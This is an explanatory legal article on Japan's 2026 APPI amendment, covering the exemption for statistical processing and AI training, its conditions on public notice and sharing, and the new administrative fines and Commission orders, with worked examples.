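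Some commenters saw these measures and the exemption as a single bargain. One wrote that industry had long awaited the relaxation for AI, but that it was inseparable from fines and collective lawsuits. Another argued that because a provider cannot know in advance whether a recipient will use the data only for statistics, the law must make cheating unprofitable and give victims a way to recover their losses.

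### Why no bill came in 2025

The Commission's January 2026 policy does not explain why it missed the 2025 target, but the timing suggests that the fines were the reason. Shimpo writes that the review did not go smoothly and mentions business opposition to the fines. In late April 2025 the Commission was still saying that both fines and collective lawsuits needed further discussion. If it had proposed the exemption alone, it would probably have lost those who supported the exemption only as part of a package.

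In its annual economic policy of June 2025, the cabinet made the reform part of a larger programme. It planned a wider law on data for the next regular session of the Diet and described the APPI amendment as support for that law, to follow as soon as the government reached a conclusion. This gave the Commission a reason to coordinate the two bills, but it came too late to explain the earlier delay.

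### What the Commission kept and dropped

On 9 January 2026 the Commission settled the dispute by keeping fines but limiting them to listed violations affecting more than 1,000 people. A fine would equal what the company had gained, and a company that had taken reasonable care to prevent the violation would not be fined. One commenter had wanted fines to cover the new rules on children's data and breach reports too. The Commission left those out but included misuse of data obtained under the statistics exemption.

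The Commission dropped collective lawsuits from this reform, citing the state of cooperation between the parties and the unresolved question of how consumer lawsuits would fit with a law that protects individuals' rights. It also put off simplifying breach reports, which businesses had wanted.

The commenters who had treated the exemption, fines and collective lawsuits as one package therefore got only part of what they asked for. A narrow fine may deter a company from selling training data, but the people in the dataset do not receive the money. Instead of collective lawsuits, the Commission proposed better communication between companies and individuals, a larger role for consumer groups in hearing complaints, and improvements to its telephone advice line.

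## The April 2026 bill and what it counts as statistics or AI training

On 7 April 2026 the cabinet approved a bill based on the Commission's January policy and submitted it to the House of Representatives, the Diet's lower house, the same day. Digital Policy Alert's *Cabinet submitted to House of Representatives the Bill amending Act on Protection* lists it as Cabinet Bill No. 54 of the 221st session. MLex's *Japan cabinet approves bill to amend personal data law for parliament submission* (2026) reports that the Commission hoped the Diet would pass it before the session ended on 17 July.

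The bill combines the statistics exemption with fines and new protections for children's data and facial data. It has no separate rules for generative AI. A developer can use the exemption only if its work fits the new definition of statistical processing in Article 2(13), which applies to AI training as it does to any other analysis.

### A companion bill on the government's own data

The cabinet approved a second bill that day, as Ochiai (2026) notes in *Japan's 2025–2026 reforms of health data, AI and clinical research*. The second bill amends the laws on digital administration and information processing so that private businesses can build services using state-held data.

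According to the government's summary of the companion bill, the prime minister issues guidelines on priority fields and data security. A business submits a plan, which the responsible minister certifies if it meets the guidelines. The business can then ask national bodies for the data it needs, and it may combine that data with data from private companies.

The minister can consult the Commission before certifying a plan, so that any doubts under the APPI come up before the business starts. The statistics exemption involves no certification, so a company that relies on it has to judge for itself whether it qualifies. Certification, however, gives a business only a right to request data. The government told the Diet that it would withhold data if releasing it would harm the public interest, according to Watanabe's July newsletter on the debate.

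The companion bill was to take effect within 18 months of promulgation. The guidelines did not yet exist in July 2026, when a presentation by the digital minister, 松本 (Matsumoto, 2026), *デジタル行財政改革取りまとめ2026 概要*, listed them as work to be done.

### The minister's argument

Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines* reports that the minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, defended the exemption by calling the use of sensitive data without consent important for developing domestic AI models. He said the bill balanced this aim with the fines and the stricter rules on children's and facial data. This aim fit the AI Basic Plan's goal of an AI-friendly Japan.

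He was blunter at a news conference in June, while the bill was before the Diet. He warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it did not narrow the gap with its global competitors, according to Digital Today's *Japan digital minister warns of AI colony*.

The exemption favors domestic AI less than this suggests. The government confirmed in the Diet that foreign companies can also use it if they have systems in place to comply with Japanese law. A large American developer that crawls Japanese websites would therefore benefit at least as much as a Japanese rival. The minister's case is stronger for records held by Japanese hospitals and companies, because those holders can choose which developers to share them with.

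### What the first reports abroad got wrong

In Japan, the cabinet approves a government bill before the Diet debates it. Some foreign reports mistakenly treated this approval as final. ThreatCluster's *Japan Eases Data Protection Laws to Boost AI Development*, a summary of an article from the technology site The Register, stated that Japan "has amended" its privacy laws and that organisations "can now" use personal data, including health data, for research without opt-in consent.

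*Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the upper house enacted the April bill on 10 July. The new exemption did not take effect on that date. Calling it a "research" exemption is misleading because it depends on what kind of result the data is used to produce. A commercial developer can therefore qualify, while a research project that produces a profile of each participant cannot. Universities were already exempt from the consent rules for academic research.

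apd.cat's *Japan will allow using personal data without consent for AI* (2026) made a different mistake. It described the reform as a model of "presumed consent", in which organisations could collect personal data without express authorisation. Under presumed consent, the law treats people as having agreed unless they object. The bill makes no assumption about what people want. For statistical processing it drops the consent requirement and imposes other duties instead, such as public notice and a written agreement between the companies. Nor was collection without consent new, since the APPI had always allowed it for most personal data.

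Other early reports correctly described the bill as still needing parliament's approval. One of them, Fisher Phillips' *Japanese Cabinet Approves APPI Amendments*, dated the cabinet decision to 6 April, perhaps because of the time difference with the United States.

Even accurate summaries could make the exemption sound wider than it was. *Japan cabinet approves personal data-law amendment bill* (Sakamaki, 2026) described "broader use of personal data for artificial-intelligence training", but its opening summary didn't mention that the training has to count as statistics. Two lawyers, Tanaka and Wachi, were more careful in *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments*, writing that the exemption includes "certain AI developments".

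### The definition in Article 2(13)

Companies in Japan already treated statistics as largely outside the APPI, because a figure that doesn't correspond to a particular person is not personal information. But no article of the act stated how far a company could take an analysis on that basis, or how the act applied to training a model. In a May 2026 newsletter on generative AI, Watanabe and three colleagues write that this left developers unsure of their legal risk.

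Article 2(13) defines statistical processing as compiling statistics or doing something similar: extracting information about the elements of a large body of information, and classifying, comparing or otherwise analysing them to create information about the trends or properties of the whole. The result must not be information about individuals, and the Commission's rules must specify the activity as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests.

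The article refers to a large body of information but gives no minimum size. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that judging a small number of people one by one would hardly fit that description. However, the wording is about the amount of information, not the number of people. A watch that records one person's pulse every few seconds for ten years produces a great deal of information. Size alone might not exclude a project using that data, though the ban on results about individuals probably would.

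**Extraction and analysis.** A company has to analyse the data, so buying a customer list and reselling it unchanged does not count. Training a language model meets this requirement fairly easily, because the developer's software splits text into small units, measures how they occur together, and adjusts the model's parameters until the model predicts the next unit well.

The result must describe trends or properties of the data as a whole. For example, three retailers would find a trend if they pooled their records and learned that people who start buying baby food soon buy fewer restaurant vouchers. A language model is harder to classify because its parameters are not a finding that anyone can read. Watanabe and colleagues think pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, probably qualifies. In this stage, the model learns general patterns of language, grammar and knowledge about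 the world from trillions of units of text.

Some of a model's knowledge about the world concerns named people, which complicates the case for including pre-training. A model that can state where a politician was born, or repeat the post about the neighbour's chemotherapy, in some sense contains information about an individual. The case therefore depends partly on how much personal data a trained model retains.

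**The result must not be about individuals.** This excludes more than personal information, because browsing records linked only to a cookie identifier are also information about an individual. If an advertising company produces a score for each cookie, the scores fail the test even though the company knows nobody's name. Legal 500 describes the excluded results as "personal information", which is narrower than the wording of the article. Nakazaki's translation, "information about individuals", is closer.

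The government gave a similarly strict reading in the Diet, saying that companies must generalise the result further than they would to make pseudonymised or anonymised information. A table with one row for each patient would therefore fail, even if a hospital had removed the names and rounded the ages so that nobody could identify the patients. A table showing how many patients in each age group recovered would pass.

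An activity that meets the rest of the definition qualifies only if it is also low risk under the Commission's rules. In effect, the Diet left the Commission to set the outer limit of the exemption. Watanabe and colleagues stress in an April commentary on the bill that the article alone does not support reading the definition as unlimited. The Commission's draft list of qualifying activities came only after enactment.

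### The data may contain names even though the result may not

All of these limits on personal detail apply to the result, not to the data that goes into the analysis. In the lower house in May, an opposition member asked whether companies could receive unpublished medical histories, with names and addresses attached, without the patients' consent. Watanabe reports that the government confirmed they could, if they used the data only for statistical processing.

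Unlike the rules on anonymised information, the exemption does not generally require a company to remove identifying details before sharing data, but the government limited sharing to data the recipient needs for the statistical work. If a company shares names that are clearly unnecessary and easy to delete, such as a column in a spreadsheet, the transfer is illegal. Finding every name in thousands of pages of doctors' notes is much harder, and the government did not want to require providers to do this in every case.

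An AI company can also have good reasons to keep identifying details for a while. Suppose the three retailers want to know whether customers who spend more at one shop spend less at the others. To find out, the AI company has to match each customer's records across the shops, which the Commission's guidance forbids a contractor to do under entrustment. The wording of Article 2(13) does not prevent matching as part of an analysis, as long as the result describes shoppers in general, but the Commission could still restrict it in its rules.

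### Which kinds of AI work qualify

Lawyers differ in how much weight they give the definition. Legal 500 reports a general expectation that typical training will fall within it, so the main difficulty will be meeting the exemption's conditions. Watanabe and colleagues warn against treating all AI development as statistical processing, and advise developers to divide their work into stages and check each one against the definition. Their approach seems safer, because a single product can involve both general training and work on individual records.

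The table shows how the definition applies to six cases. The government's answers come from the Diet debate and concern broad types of use, not particular products. The lawyers wrote in April and May 2026, before the bill passed.

| Kind of work | Does it qualify? | Reason | Whose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a general language model | Probably | The model learns general patterns from a very large body of text | Lawyers |
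| Fine-tuning a model on one person's history | Probably not | The model learns that person's tastes or behaviour | Lawyers |
| Retrieving personal records when someone uses the system | No, it needs another legal basis | The system looks up and uses the individual record | Lawyers |
| Giving a job applicant a hiring score | No | The score is about that applicant | Government, on scoring individuals generally |
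| Giving a borrower a credit score | No | The score is about that borrower | Government, on scoring individuals generally |
| Showing a patient a prediction of their health risk | No | The prediction is about that patient | Neither addressed this case directly; it follows from the government's answer on scoring |

A "no" in the table means that the company cannot rely on the statistics exemption and must follow the ordinary rules. The activity can still be legal under those rules. For example, a bank can score loan applicants with data it collected for that purpose, and a hospital can use a patient's records to care for that patient.

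Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, may or may not qualify. Watanabe and colleagues think it may if the aim is to add general knowledge of a field. For example, an insurer could train a model on a million past claims to teach it how claims usually proceed. If the insurer instead trains an assistant on one customer's messages to anticipate what she wants, the training may not qualify because the result is about her.

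The same distinction applies to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers the raters prefer. The lawyers think anonymised ratings of general quality may qualify, but that learning a particular user's preferences may not.

Retrieval is a simpler case. When an employee asks a chatbot about a customer and the system fetches that customer's file, nobody is looking for a trend, and the system does not need to learn anything from the file.

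### Training a model that will later judge individuals

The table's answers on hiring, credit and health concern the score a finished system gives a person. It is harder to say whether a company may use the exemption to train such a system.

During training, a credit model learns how income and past debts relate to missed repayments across many borrowers, which is a trend rather than information about a particular person. The lender obtains information about an individual only later, when it enters an applicant's details. On this reading, the training could qualify under Article 2(13), but the scoring would have to comply with the ordinary rules.

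Watanabe and colleagues are more doubtful. They write that a developer who collected sensitive data under the exemption for pre-training, then used it to build a hiring or credit model, would probably exceed its announced purpose. A developer could avoid this problem by announcing the credit model from the start, but Watanabe and colleagues also think that systems for judging or selecting individuals conflict with the aim of the exemption. The sharing rules partly support this view, because they require the recipient to handle the data solely for statistical processing. A lender that wants the data to score applicants arguably has another purpose too.

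But if that objection holds for credit, it seems to hold for medicine too, since a system that helps doctors detect cancer is also built to make predictions about individual patients. Yet the same lawyers list AI for medical support among the projects that the exemption could make easier. The minister in charge of the bill seems to have had such projects in mind too. When he told the Diet that providers should remove names that are clearly unnecessary, he gave the example of following pancreatic cancer through a series of images.

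The Commission could resolve this by using its power to specify low-risk activities. It could allow companies to train diagnostic systems on shared data but not systems that decide who gets a loan or a job, on the ground that those are more likely to harm people. But the harm in both cases would come from how someone uses the finished model, while the definition of statistical processing covers how a company makes it.

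The retailers face the same uncertainty, because many retailers would want to use a model of shopping habits both to plan stock and to choose offers for named customers. The model seems to qualify for the exemption if they use it to plan stock. They could not rely on the exemption to choose offers, because the government has said that advertising and sales aimed at particular people are not statistical processing.

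## The two ways to use data without consent, and their conditions

The statistics exemption consists of two rules. The collection rule, Article 30-2(1) to (4), lets a company acquire sensitive personal information without consent if the information is already public. The sharing rule, Article 30-2(5) to (9), lets a company give personal information to another organisation without consent, whether or not the information is public. Article 31-3 applies similar terms to personally referable information such as browsing histories. Watanabe went through the bill's version of Article 30-2 paragraph by paragraph in his May 2026 newsletter on statistical data services, and the Diet later passed the government's text unchanged.

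Under both rules, a company must publish what it is doing, but it does not have to contact the people whose data it uses or get their consent.

### Collecting sensitive data that is already public

The collection rule removes the consent requirement in Article 20(2), but only if the company collects the information solely for statistical processing or to supply it to someone else for statistical processing. Suppose a developer collects posts about illness to train a general language model and also to sell insurers a list of the people who are ill. Because of the list, the developer cannot use the rule for any of the posts.

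The information must also be public when the developer collects it. In a commentary on the promulgated act, Watanabe gives the examples of an illness or belief that someone mentions in a public profile, and sensitive facts in newspaper articles or published interviews. Companies could already collect most such facts without consent, so the amendment mainly adds what private individuals publish about each other, such as the post about the neighbour's chemotherapy.

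The collection rule depends on the source of the data as well as its content. A developer that takes a medical history from a closed database cannot use the rule, even if the same facts appear on a public website. Because the test applies at the time of collection, a developer could apparently keep a post that its writer deleted a week later.

Before collecting anything, the developer must publish its name and the statistical processing it plans, or state that it will supply the information to others. It can do this online or in another way the Commission's rules allow, and the rules may require it to publish more. Watanabe expects notices to give the sources of the data, the kinds of information involved and a contact point. A general statement in a privacy policy that data may be shared with contractors is not enough.

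The notice must stay up for as long as the developer handles the information, including copies and edited versions. This is more demanding for AI than for a one-off survey, because developers often change their training data, and sometimes the model's purpose, during a project. They must announce changes before making them, except for formal ones, such as a new company name, which they can announce afterwards.

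Article 30-2(4) limits the developer to the uses in its notice, with a few exceptions such as uses that another law authorises. A research team that collected posts to study language could not hand them to the sales department. But the developer writes the notice and can revise it, so it can move from one statistical project to another if it announces the new one first. It cannot use the posts for anything other than statistics, even if it announces the change.

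### Sharing data that was never public

The sharing rule removes the Article 27(1) requirement to get consent before giving personal data to a third party. It also lifts Article 18's limit on the purposes data can be used for, so a retailer can share records that it collected only to make deliveries. Watanabe warns against confusing the two rules, because only the collection rule requires the data to be public.

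The transfer must meet these conditions:

1. The recipient is a business or a public body, and it needs the information solely for statistical processing.
2. The provider and the recipient each publish both of their names, the statistical processing planned, and anything else that the Commission's rules require.
3. They agree, on paper or electronically, that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5).
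4. The provider did not itself receive the information under the exemption.
5. A recipient abroad has a data protection system that meets the Commission's standards.

Watanabe points out that the written agreement only has to make clear which provision the parties are using, because the act itself bans other uses. He still advises the parties to write down the data fields, the security measures and the bans on other uses and onward transfer.

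After the transfer, the recipient must keep its notice published for as long as it handles the data. If it wants to change the statistical work, it and the provider must both publish the change first, so the provider can block the change by refusing to publish. No one has a similar power over a developer that has collected posts from the web for its own training.

The act sets no fixed limit on the kinds of information a provider may share. Watanabe's slides, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (2026), list the raw data that the government told the lower house could qualify: names, device identifiers, geographical coordinates, times, and epidemiological data including medical histories. The ban on sending clearly unnecessary names still applies.

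Article 31-3 covers data that identifies people only when combined with other records. Suppose an advertising network holds browsing histories filed under cookie identifiers, and a retailer can match those cookies to its named customers. Under Article 31, the network would normally have to check that the customers had consented before it supplied the histories. Article 31-3 lets the network supply them for statistical processing without this check.

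Once the retailer acquires the histories as personal data, it has the same kinds of duties as other recipients, including public notice and limits on use. Watanabe sees this as closing a loophole, since companies might otherwise avoid the restrictions by trading data that doesn't quite count as personal. This treatment also answers one of the questions Shimpo raised in 2025, which was whether the exemption would cover web-tracking data.

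### Restrictions that stay with the data

When a person consents to an ordinary transfer, the recipient can use the data for its own announced purposes and may later share it again with consent. Article 30-2(9) limits a company that receives data under the exemption to what it needs for the published statistical processing, with exceptions such as legal obligations. The government told the Diet that even a quick look at someone's record for another reason would break the law. For example, an engineer at an AI company could not legally search the training data for an acquaintance.

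The exemption allows only one transfer of the same data. A crawling company that announced this purpose from the start could supply posts to a developer, but the developer could not use the exemption to pass them to another developer, even after processing or copying them.

Other onward transfers are mostly illegal too. Article 30-2(10) overrides the ordinary rules on consent and opt-out, so the person's consent does not appear to be enough to permit a transfer. The main exceptions are the crawler's single transfer and transfers that another law authorises. Article 30-2(11) extends the ban to information that does not count as personal data, such as loose text or partly processed records.

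The recipient can still get outside help, because the provisions on entrustment continue to apply in an adapted form. A developer could presumably hire a cloud company to run the training, as long as the cloud company worked only on the developer's behalf.

Articles 23 to 25 also require companies that hold data under the exemption to keep it secure and supervise their employees and contractors. These duties normally cover only personal data, so without the extension in Article 30-2(14), they might not have applied to a collection of web pages not organised by person.

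These restrictions all apply after the data has reached the recipient. They make misuse illegal, but the provider has little way to detect it unless the contract includes a right to inspect. The published notice wouldn't reveal a violation either.

### Recipients outside Japan

A company abroad can receive data under the sharing rule only if it has a system that meets the Commission's standards. Under Article 30-2(13), the Japanese provider must take steps to ensure that the recipient maintains the required protection, and must publish information about those steps. Article 28(3) does not apply here, although in an ordinary transfer of this kind it requires the provider to give similar information to people who ask for it.

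Watanabe describes this as replacing the consent rule for foreign transfers with continuing duties for the provider, but the government told the Diet that the exemption does not relax the existing rules on such transfers. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a provider could already send data to a foreign recipient with a qualifying system without the separate consent required by Article 28. The provider still needed ordinary consent under Article 27(1), and the exemption removes that requirement. A foreign company without a qualifying system cannot receive data under the exemption.

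A member of the Diet asked what would happen if a company trained a model on cloud servers abroad and a foreign authority seized the data. The government replied that where such a risk exists, the company must either inform people and get their consent, or control the risk through contracts and supervision of its contractors. Choosing a cloud provider's Japanese data centre is not enough to rule out this risk, so Watanabe advises companies to check where every contractor and subcontractor stores the data and what access the government there has to it.

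Another concern was that a company under a foreign government's control might collect data supposedly for statistics, then use it for intelligence work or to profile people in Japan. The Japanese government pointed to the public notices, the ban on other uses, the fines, and cooperation with foreign authorities and the Japanese police. These measures may deter a company that wants to keep doing business in Japan, but they seem much weaker against a foreign intelligence service.

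The better protection for unpublished records is that the exemption never requires anyone to share them, so a retailer or hospital can refuse a recipient it does not trust.

### What a person can still do

Neither rule gives people a right to object. The minister responsible confirmed in the lower house that finding a notice does not by itself entitle someone to make the provider exclude their information.

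Even finding the notice may be difficult. The neighbour with cancer would have to learn that the post existed, work out which developers had copied it, and look for a notice on each developer's website. A retailer's customers have a better chance of finding it because they know whose website to check.

Articles 33 to 40 of the APPI also give people the right to ask a company to disclose, correct or stop using the personal data it holds about them. Watanabe's commentaries do not list these rights among the provisions that the exemption overrides, so these rights probably still apply, within their usual limits.

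**Disclosure.** A customer can ask a retailer for the data it holds about her. She can probably ask the AI company too, if it keeps the records in a database organised for looking up particular people. The neighbour probably could not use this right for a post in scraped text, because it is usually not organised that way.

**Stopping use and deletion.** Under Article 35, people can demand that a company stop using or delete their data if it acquired or used the data illegally, and that it stop any illegal sharing of their data. A retailer that shared records without publishing the required notice would have no exemption, so it would have broken Article 27(1). People can also make these demands if the company no longer needs the data, a serious leak has occurred, or the handling is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. A general dislike of AI training does not seem to be enough.

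The amendment strengthens rights over facial data and the data of children under 16. People can demand that a company stop using such data about them even if the company has done nothing illegal, though children generally act through their legal representatives. Both rights have exceptions. One exception for children's data lets a company refuse if it obtained the data lawfully, and an expert witness told the Diet that this exception might be too broad. It could matter a good deal for AI training, since a company that has met the conditions for using data without consent has obtained the data lawfully.

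The closest thing to a right to object to web crawling is a request not to collect data from a particular site. The Commission told OpenAI in 2023 to respect such requests. Watanabe expects developers to keep following this as a guideline after the amendment, but it comes from a warning to one company rather than from the exemption itself.

### When entrustment is still the better choice

Companies will still be able to share data by entrustment, so some will have a choice. The amendment also tightens entrustment, and Baker McKenzie (2026) lists new obligations for data processors among the bill's main changes. Under the new Article 30-3, contractors themselves have a duty not to use data beyond what their work for the client requires. Until now, the act has mainly controlled contractors through the client's duty to supervise them.

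The table compares the duties after the amendment takes effect.

| Point | Entrustment | Sharing under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the recipient | Contractor working for the provider | Independent third party |
| Public notice naming both parties | Not required | Required from both, before the transfer and while the recipient handles the data |
| Written agreement | A contract that defines and controls the work | Must state that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5) |
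| Supervision by the provider | Required under Article 25 | Not required under Article 25 |
| Recipient's use for its own business | Illegal under Article 30-3 | Allowed for the published statistical processing |
| Results about individuals | Allowed if the client may lawfully produce them | Not allowed |
| Combining several companies' data | Contractor should keep each client's records apart and combine only totals | Allowed for statistical processing, but matching customers is legally uncertain |
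| Passing data on | Limited by the contract and the client's instructions | Illegal, with narrow exceptions |
| Sensitive data | No extra conditions once lawfully acquired | Commission rules may require a more detailed notice |
| Recipient abroad | Must satisfy Article 28 | Must have a qualifying system, which the provider monitors |

Watanabe says the exemption shifts burdens rather than clearly reducing them. The provider no longer has to supervise the recipient as its contractor, but both parties have to publish notices and keep them accurate. He advises companies to use the exemption only if entrustment is not enough.

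Entrustment will be enough for many jobs. A shop that wants an analyst to calculate average spending by region has little reason to use the exemption and reveal the project and the analyst's name to competitors. A bank that wants a contractor to score its own loan applicants has to use entrustment, because the exemption does not allow scores for individuals. Entrustment may also be simpler for a hospital that needs an outside company to compile statistics from patient records, because it avoids any extra notice requirements for sensitive data.

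The exemption makes more sense when the recipient wants to build something for its own business, such as a general model to sell. Entrustment does not allow this, so Watanabe's comparison of the two arrangements' burdens matters less here.

The number of companies providing data also matters. In a joint project, an industry association could write one notice and one agreement for all its members, which would spread the cost. If every member insisted on its own wording, the exemption could easily involve more work than entrustment.

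Companies cannot yet make this choice. Watanabe guessed in May 2026 that the exemption would take effect on 1 April 2028. Companies that want to start earlier without asking for consent will mostly have to rely on entrustment. Watanabe advises them to specify in their contracts what data the contractor receives, who can see it and when the contractor must delete it.

### Three retailers and 100,000 customers

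Suppose the exemption is in force and the three retailers from the earlier example together have records of 100,000 customers. An AI developer wants to use two years of purchases to train a model that forecasts demand for groups of products. It plans to sell the model to other shops to help them plan their stock. The Commission has not ruled on a case like this, so this example applies the conditions as Watanabe describes them.

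Each retailer publishes a notice with its own name, the developer's name and a description of the project. The developer publishes the same description and names all three retailers. The simplest solution would be for all four companies to post one shared notice on their websites before any data is transferred. It should state that the developer will train a demand-forecasting model on purchase records and sell the model to other shops. "Data analysis to improve services" would probably be too vague.

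**The contract.** Each retailer needs a written agreement with the developer stating that the transfer falls under Article 30-2(5). A careful retailer would add more:

- a list of the fields it will send, and a ban on trying to work out who the customers are
- a duty to agree on any change to the public notice
- a right to inspect how the developer uses the records
- a date for deleting them, and the right to end the contract if the developer misuses them

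These clauses also protect the retailer. The government told the Diet that providers who simply believed the recipient's promises could be fined if the recipient misused the data.

**The fields.** The retailers may send what the developer needs for the forecast. Whether a particular field qualifies depends on the project:

| Field | Can the retailers send it? |
|---|---|
| Products, prices and purchase dates | Yes, since the model learns from these |
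| Age group and district | Yes, if demand differs between them |
| Customer number | Probably, if the model needs to follow repeat purchases; a random code would usually do |
| Name, street address and telephone number | No, if they are in separate columns that the retailer can easily delete |
| Notes about a customer's illness | Only if the project needs them, for example to forecast demand for special diets |
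| Email address, to match customers across the shops | Unclear |

Matching is the most difficult of these. The definition of statistical processing does not rule it out as a step towards a general finding. But Watanabe thinks the exemption is unlikely to allow matching one person's records across services, because he regards that as processing about individuals.

That reading seems stricter than the exemption's purpose requires, because the Commission cited demand for analysis across companies as a reason for the proposal in its February 2025 paper. Until the Commission settles the point, though, the developer would be safer training on the three sets without linking customers across them.

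The developer may keep and sell the finished model if it contains no information about individuals. Watanabe accepts that training a general model can qualify for the exemption, but in two newsletter passages he lists reusing the data for AI training or to improve the recipient's own services among the practices it would hardly allow. These passages make most sense as a warning against training that the parties have not announced, so the retailers' notice should mention the sale of the model from the start.

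The developer may keep the customer records only while it needs them for the published work. Watanabe describes no fixed deletion deadline under the exemption, but Article 22 already requires companies to try to delete personal data promptly once they no longer need it. If the developer keeps a backup for another year, the notice must stay up for that year too.

Tables that the developer produces from the records can also expose individuals if they are too detailed. Dividing the customers by 50 districts, eight age groups and sex gives 800 groups with an average of 125 people each. Dividing each group's purchases by month and by 20 product categories then gives 192,000 cells for a year, almost twice the number of customers. Some cells may describe the shopping of a single person whom a neighbour could recognise. Watanabe recommends setting a minimum number of people per cell, merging cells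 that fall below it, and checking unusually high or low values.

**A score for each customer.** Six months later, one retailer asks the developer which of its customers are likely to stop shopping there, so that it can send them vouchers. The developer still has the records and could run the model on them, but using the shared records to score a particular customer would break the exemption's limits, even if the retailer never sent a voucher.

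Publishing a new notice would not help, because a score about one customer is not statistical processing. The developer could add another statistical project to the notice, such as forecasting how many customers in each district will leave, if it and the retailers announced the change first.

The retailer may still be able to get its scores by running the finished model on its own customer files, which it did not receive under the exemption. The ordinary rules would then apply, including the requirement that scoring fit the purposes the retailer had announced to its customers. But if the retailer and the developer had planned the scores from the start, the developer would have received the records for a purpose other than statistics, and the original transfer might have needed the customers' consent.

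## Fines, criminal penalties and the stricter rules in the same law

If the developer in the last example used the shared records to score customers and sold the scores to the retailer, the Commission could impose an administrative fine, which is a new penalty. The act also makes it easier for the Commission to issue orders, raises criminal penalties, and tightens the rules on facial data, children's data, contractors and list brokers. Most of these changes take effect by July 2028, like the statistics exemption, but some of the penalty provisions start on 17 January 2027.

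### When the Commission can impose a fine

Articles 148-3 to 148-17 aim to stop companies from profiting when they break the law. According to PwC Legal Japan's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the Commission can order a company to pay only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The company committed one of four kinds of violation.
2. It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
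3. It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
4. The harm to people's rights and interests was significant.
5. The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

Payment "for stopping" would cover, for example, a website that posts people's personal details and charges them for removal. The four kinds of violation are:

- **Improper use (Article 19).** This covers only the worst cases, mainly giving personal information to someone who is likely to use it for illegal acts or unjust discrimination.
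- **Improper acquisition (Article 20(1)).** The company obtains personal information by deception or other improper means, and uses it.
- **Unlawful sharing (Article 27(1)).** The company gives personal data to a third party without consent or a valid exception.
- **Misuse of the statistics exemption (Articles 30-2 and 31-3).** For example, the company sells the data without turning it into statistics, or profits from using it for something else.

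The fine equals the value of what the company received for the violation, regardless of its turnover. A cabinet order will set the calculation method. Watanabe expects it to be hard to establish how much of a company's income came from a violation. That should be simple when a company sells records, but not when a retailer uses another shop's exempt records to decide which of its own customers get vouchers. Nobody pays the retailer for doing this, so the case might not meet the second condition.

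The fine is higher for a company that has been fined before and lower for one that voluntarily reports its own violation to the Commission. Repeat offenders therefore seem to be the only companies that must pay more than they received from the violation. A company that reports itself may keep part of the proceeds, but the Commission learns of a violation it might otherwise have missed.

### Two sales of customer records

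Suppose an AI company receives purchase records under the exemption to train a demand-forecasting model, then sells the raw records to a marketing firm for 200 yen per customer. It would receive 10 million yen for the records of 50,000 customers, or 180,000 yen for those of 900.

| Condition | 50,000 customers | 900 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Listed violation | Yes, misuse of the exemption | Yes, misuse of the exemption |
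| Payment | 10 million yen | 180,000 yen |
| Lack of reasonable care | Yes, the sale was deliberate | Yes, the sale was deliberate |
| Significant harm | Probably, but the Commission's rules will matter | Probably, but the Commission's rules will matter |
| More than 1,000 people | Yes | No |
| **Fine** | **About 10 million yen** | **None** |

The threshold is based on the number of people, so a file of 50,000 purchases by 900 shoppers would also fall below it. The price and type of data don't matter, so the Commission could not fine the company even if it sold the medical histories of 900 patients for 10 million yen. If the Commission does not add small sales together, a seller could avoid a fine by splitting a large list into batches of 900. These small sales are still illegal, and the Commission can order the company to stop. The seller may also face prosecution, as explained below.

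Even for the larger sale, the fine is a weak deterrent if the seller does not expect the Commission to find out. A seller who puts the chance of being found out at one in four would expect to pay an average of 2.5 million yen in fines on a sale that brings in 10 million yen.

In its request for the 2027 tax reform, *令和９年度地方税制改正（税負担軽減措置等）要望事項*, the Commission asks that companies not be allowed to deduct these fines from taxable income. At an illustrative tax rate of 30%, the company in the larger sale would break even if it could deduct the fine. If it could not, it would still owe 3 million yen in tax on the sale, leaving it that much worse off than if it had never sold the records.

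### A supplier deceived by its recipient

During the upper house debate, a member raised the case of a company that supplies data because the recipient says it will develop AI within the exemption, when the recipient actually uses the data to build profiles of individuals. According to Watanabe, the government answered that the supplier would probably escape a fine if it had taken reasonable care. A supplier that merely took the recipient's word would not have taken such care and could be fined.

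If this recipient never needed the data solely for statistical processing, the supplier may have shared personal data without consent or a valid exception. The supplier's fine would depend on what it received for the data. A retailer that received 3 million yen for its records would owe about 3 million, even if the recipient earned 20 million from the profiles. A retailer that received nothing of value would apparently owe no fine.

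What counts as reasonable care will depend on the size of the business, the nature and amount of the information, and how the business handles it. The government promised to explain its approach in guidelines. PwC Legal Japan expects the lack of a proper compliance system to count heavily against a company.

Watanabe advises suppliers to get a written statement of what the recipient will do, which data it needs and how it will protect the data, and to keep a record of how they assessed it. After the transfer, Watanabe advises them to regularly compare what the recipient does with what it has published. A small retailer may struggle to check an AI company's training process. It can more easily send fewer fields and insist on a right to inspect.

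The government also said that a company would not automatically face a fine if its results could be traced to individuals even though it had taken reasonable technical measures.

### Easier orders

The Commission's existing powers were hard to use because it normally had to issue a recommendation first, and could issue an order only if the company ignored it without good reason and serious harm was imminent. In *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), an interview given in May while the bill was before the Diet, the administrative law scholar Katsuya Uga says the Commission had issued only one emergency order in 20 years. This was presumably the order against a list broker that Watanabe mentions in his summary of the Commission's report for the year to March 2026.

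| Point | Before | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order, after a recommendation | Serious harm must be imminent | A risk of serious harm is enough |
| Emergency order, without a recommendation | Harm must already have occurred | Imminent harm is enough |
| What the Commission can demand | Stopping and correcting the violation | Also notifying the people affected or making the violation public |
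| Companies that provide services to the violator | No specific power | The Commission can ask them to help stop the violation |

If the Commission learns that an AI company is about to sell hospital records it received under the exemption, it can order the company not to sell them under the new rules. Previously, it would first have had to recommend that the company stop, or wait until the sale had harmed someone.

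The last row concerns Article 148-2, which covers businesses such as cloud and hosting companies. Baker McKenzie wrote that the Commission could "require" them to act, but Uga and Watanabe describe the new power as a request. It is still unclear whether a business has to comply and whether its customer could sue it for doing so.

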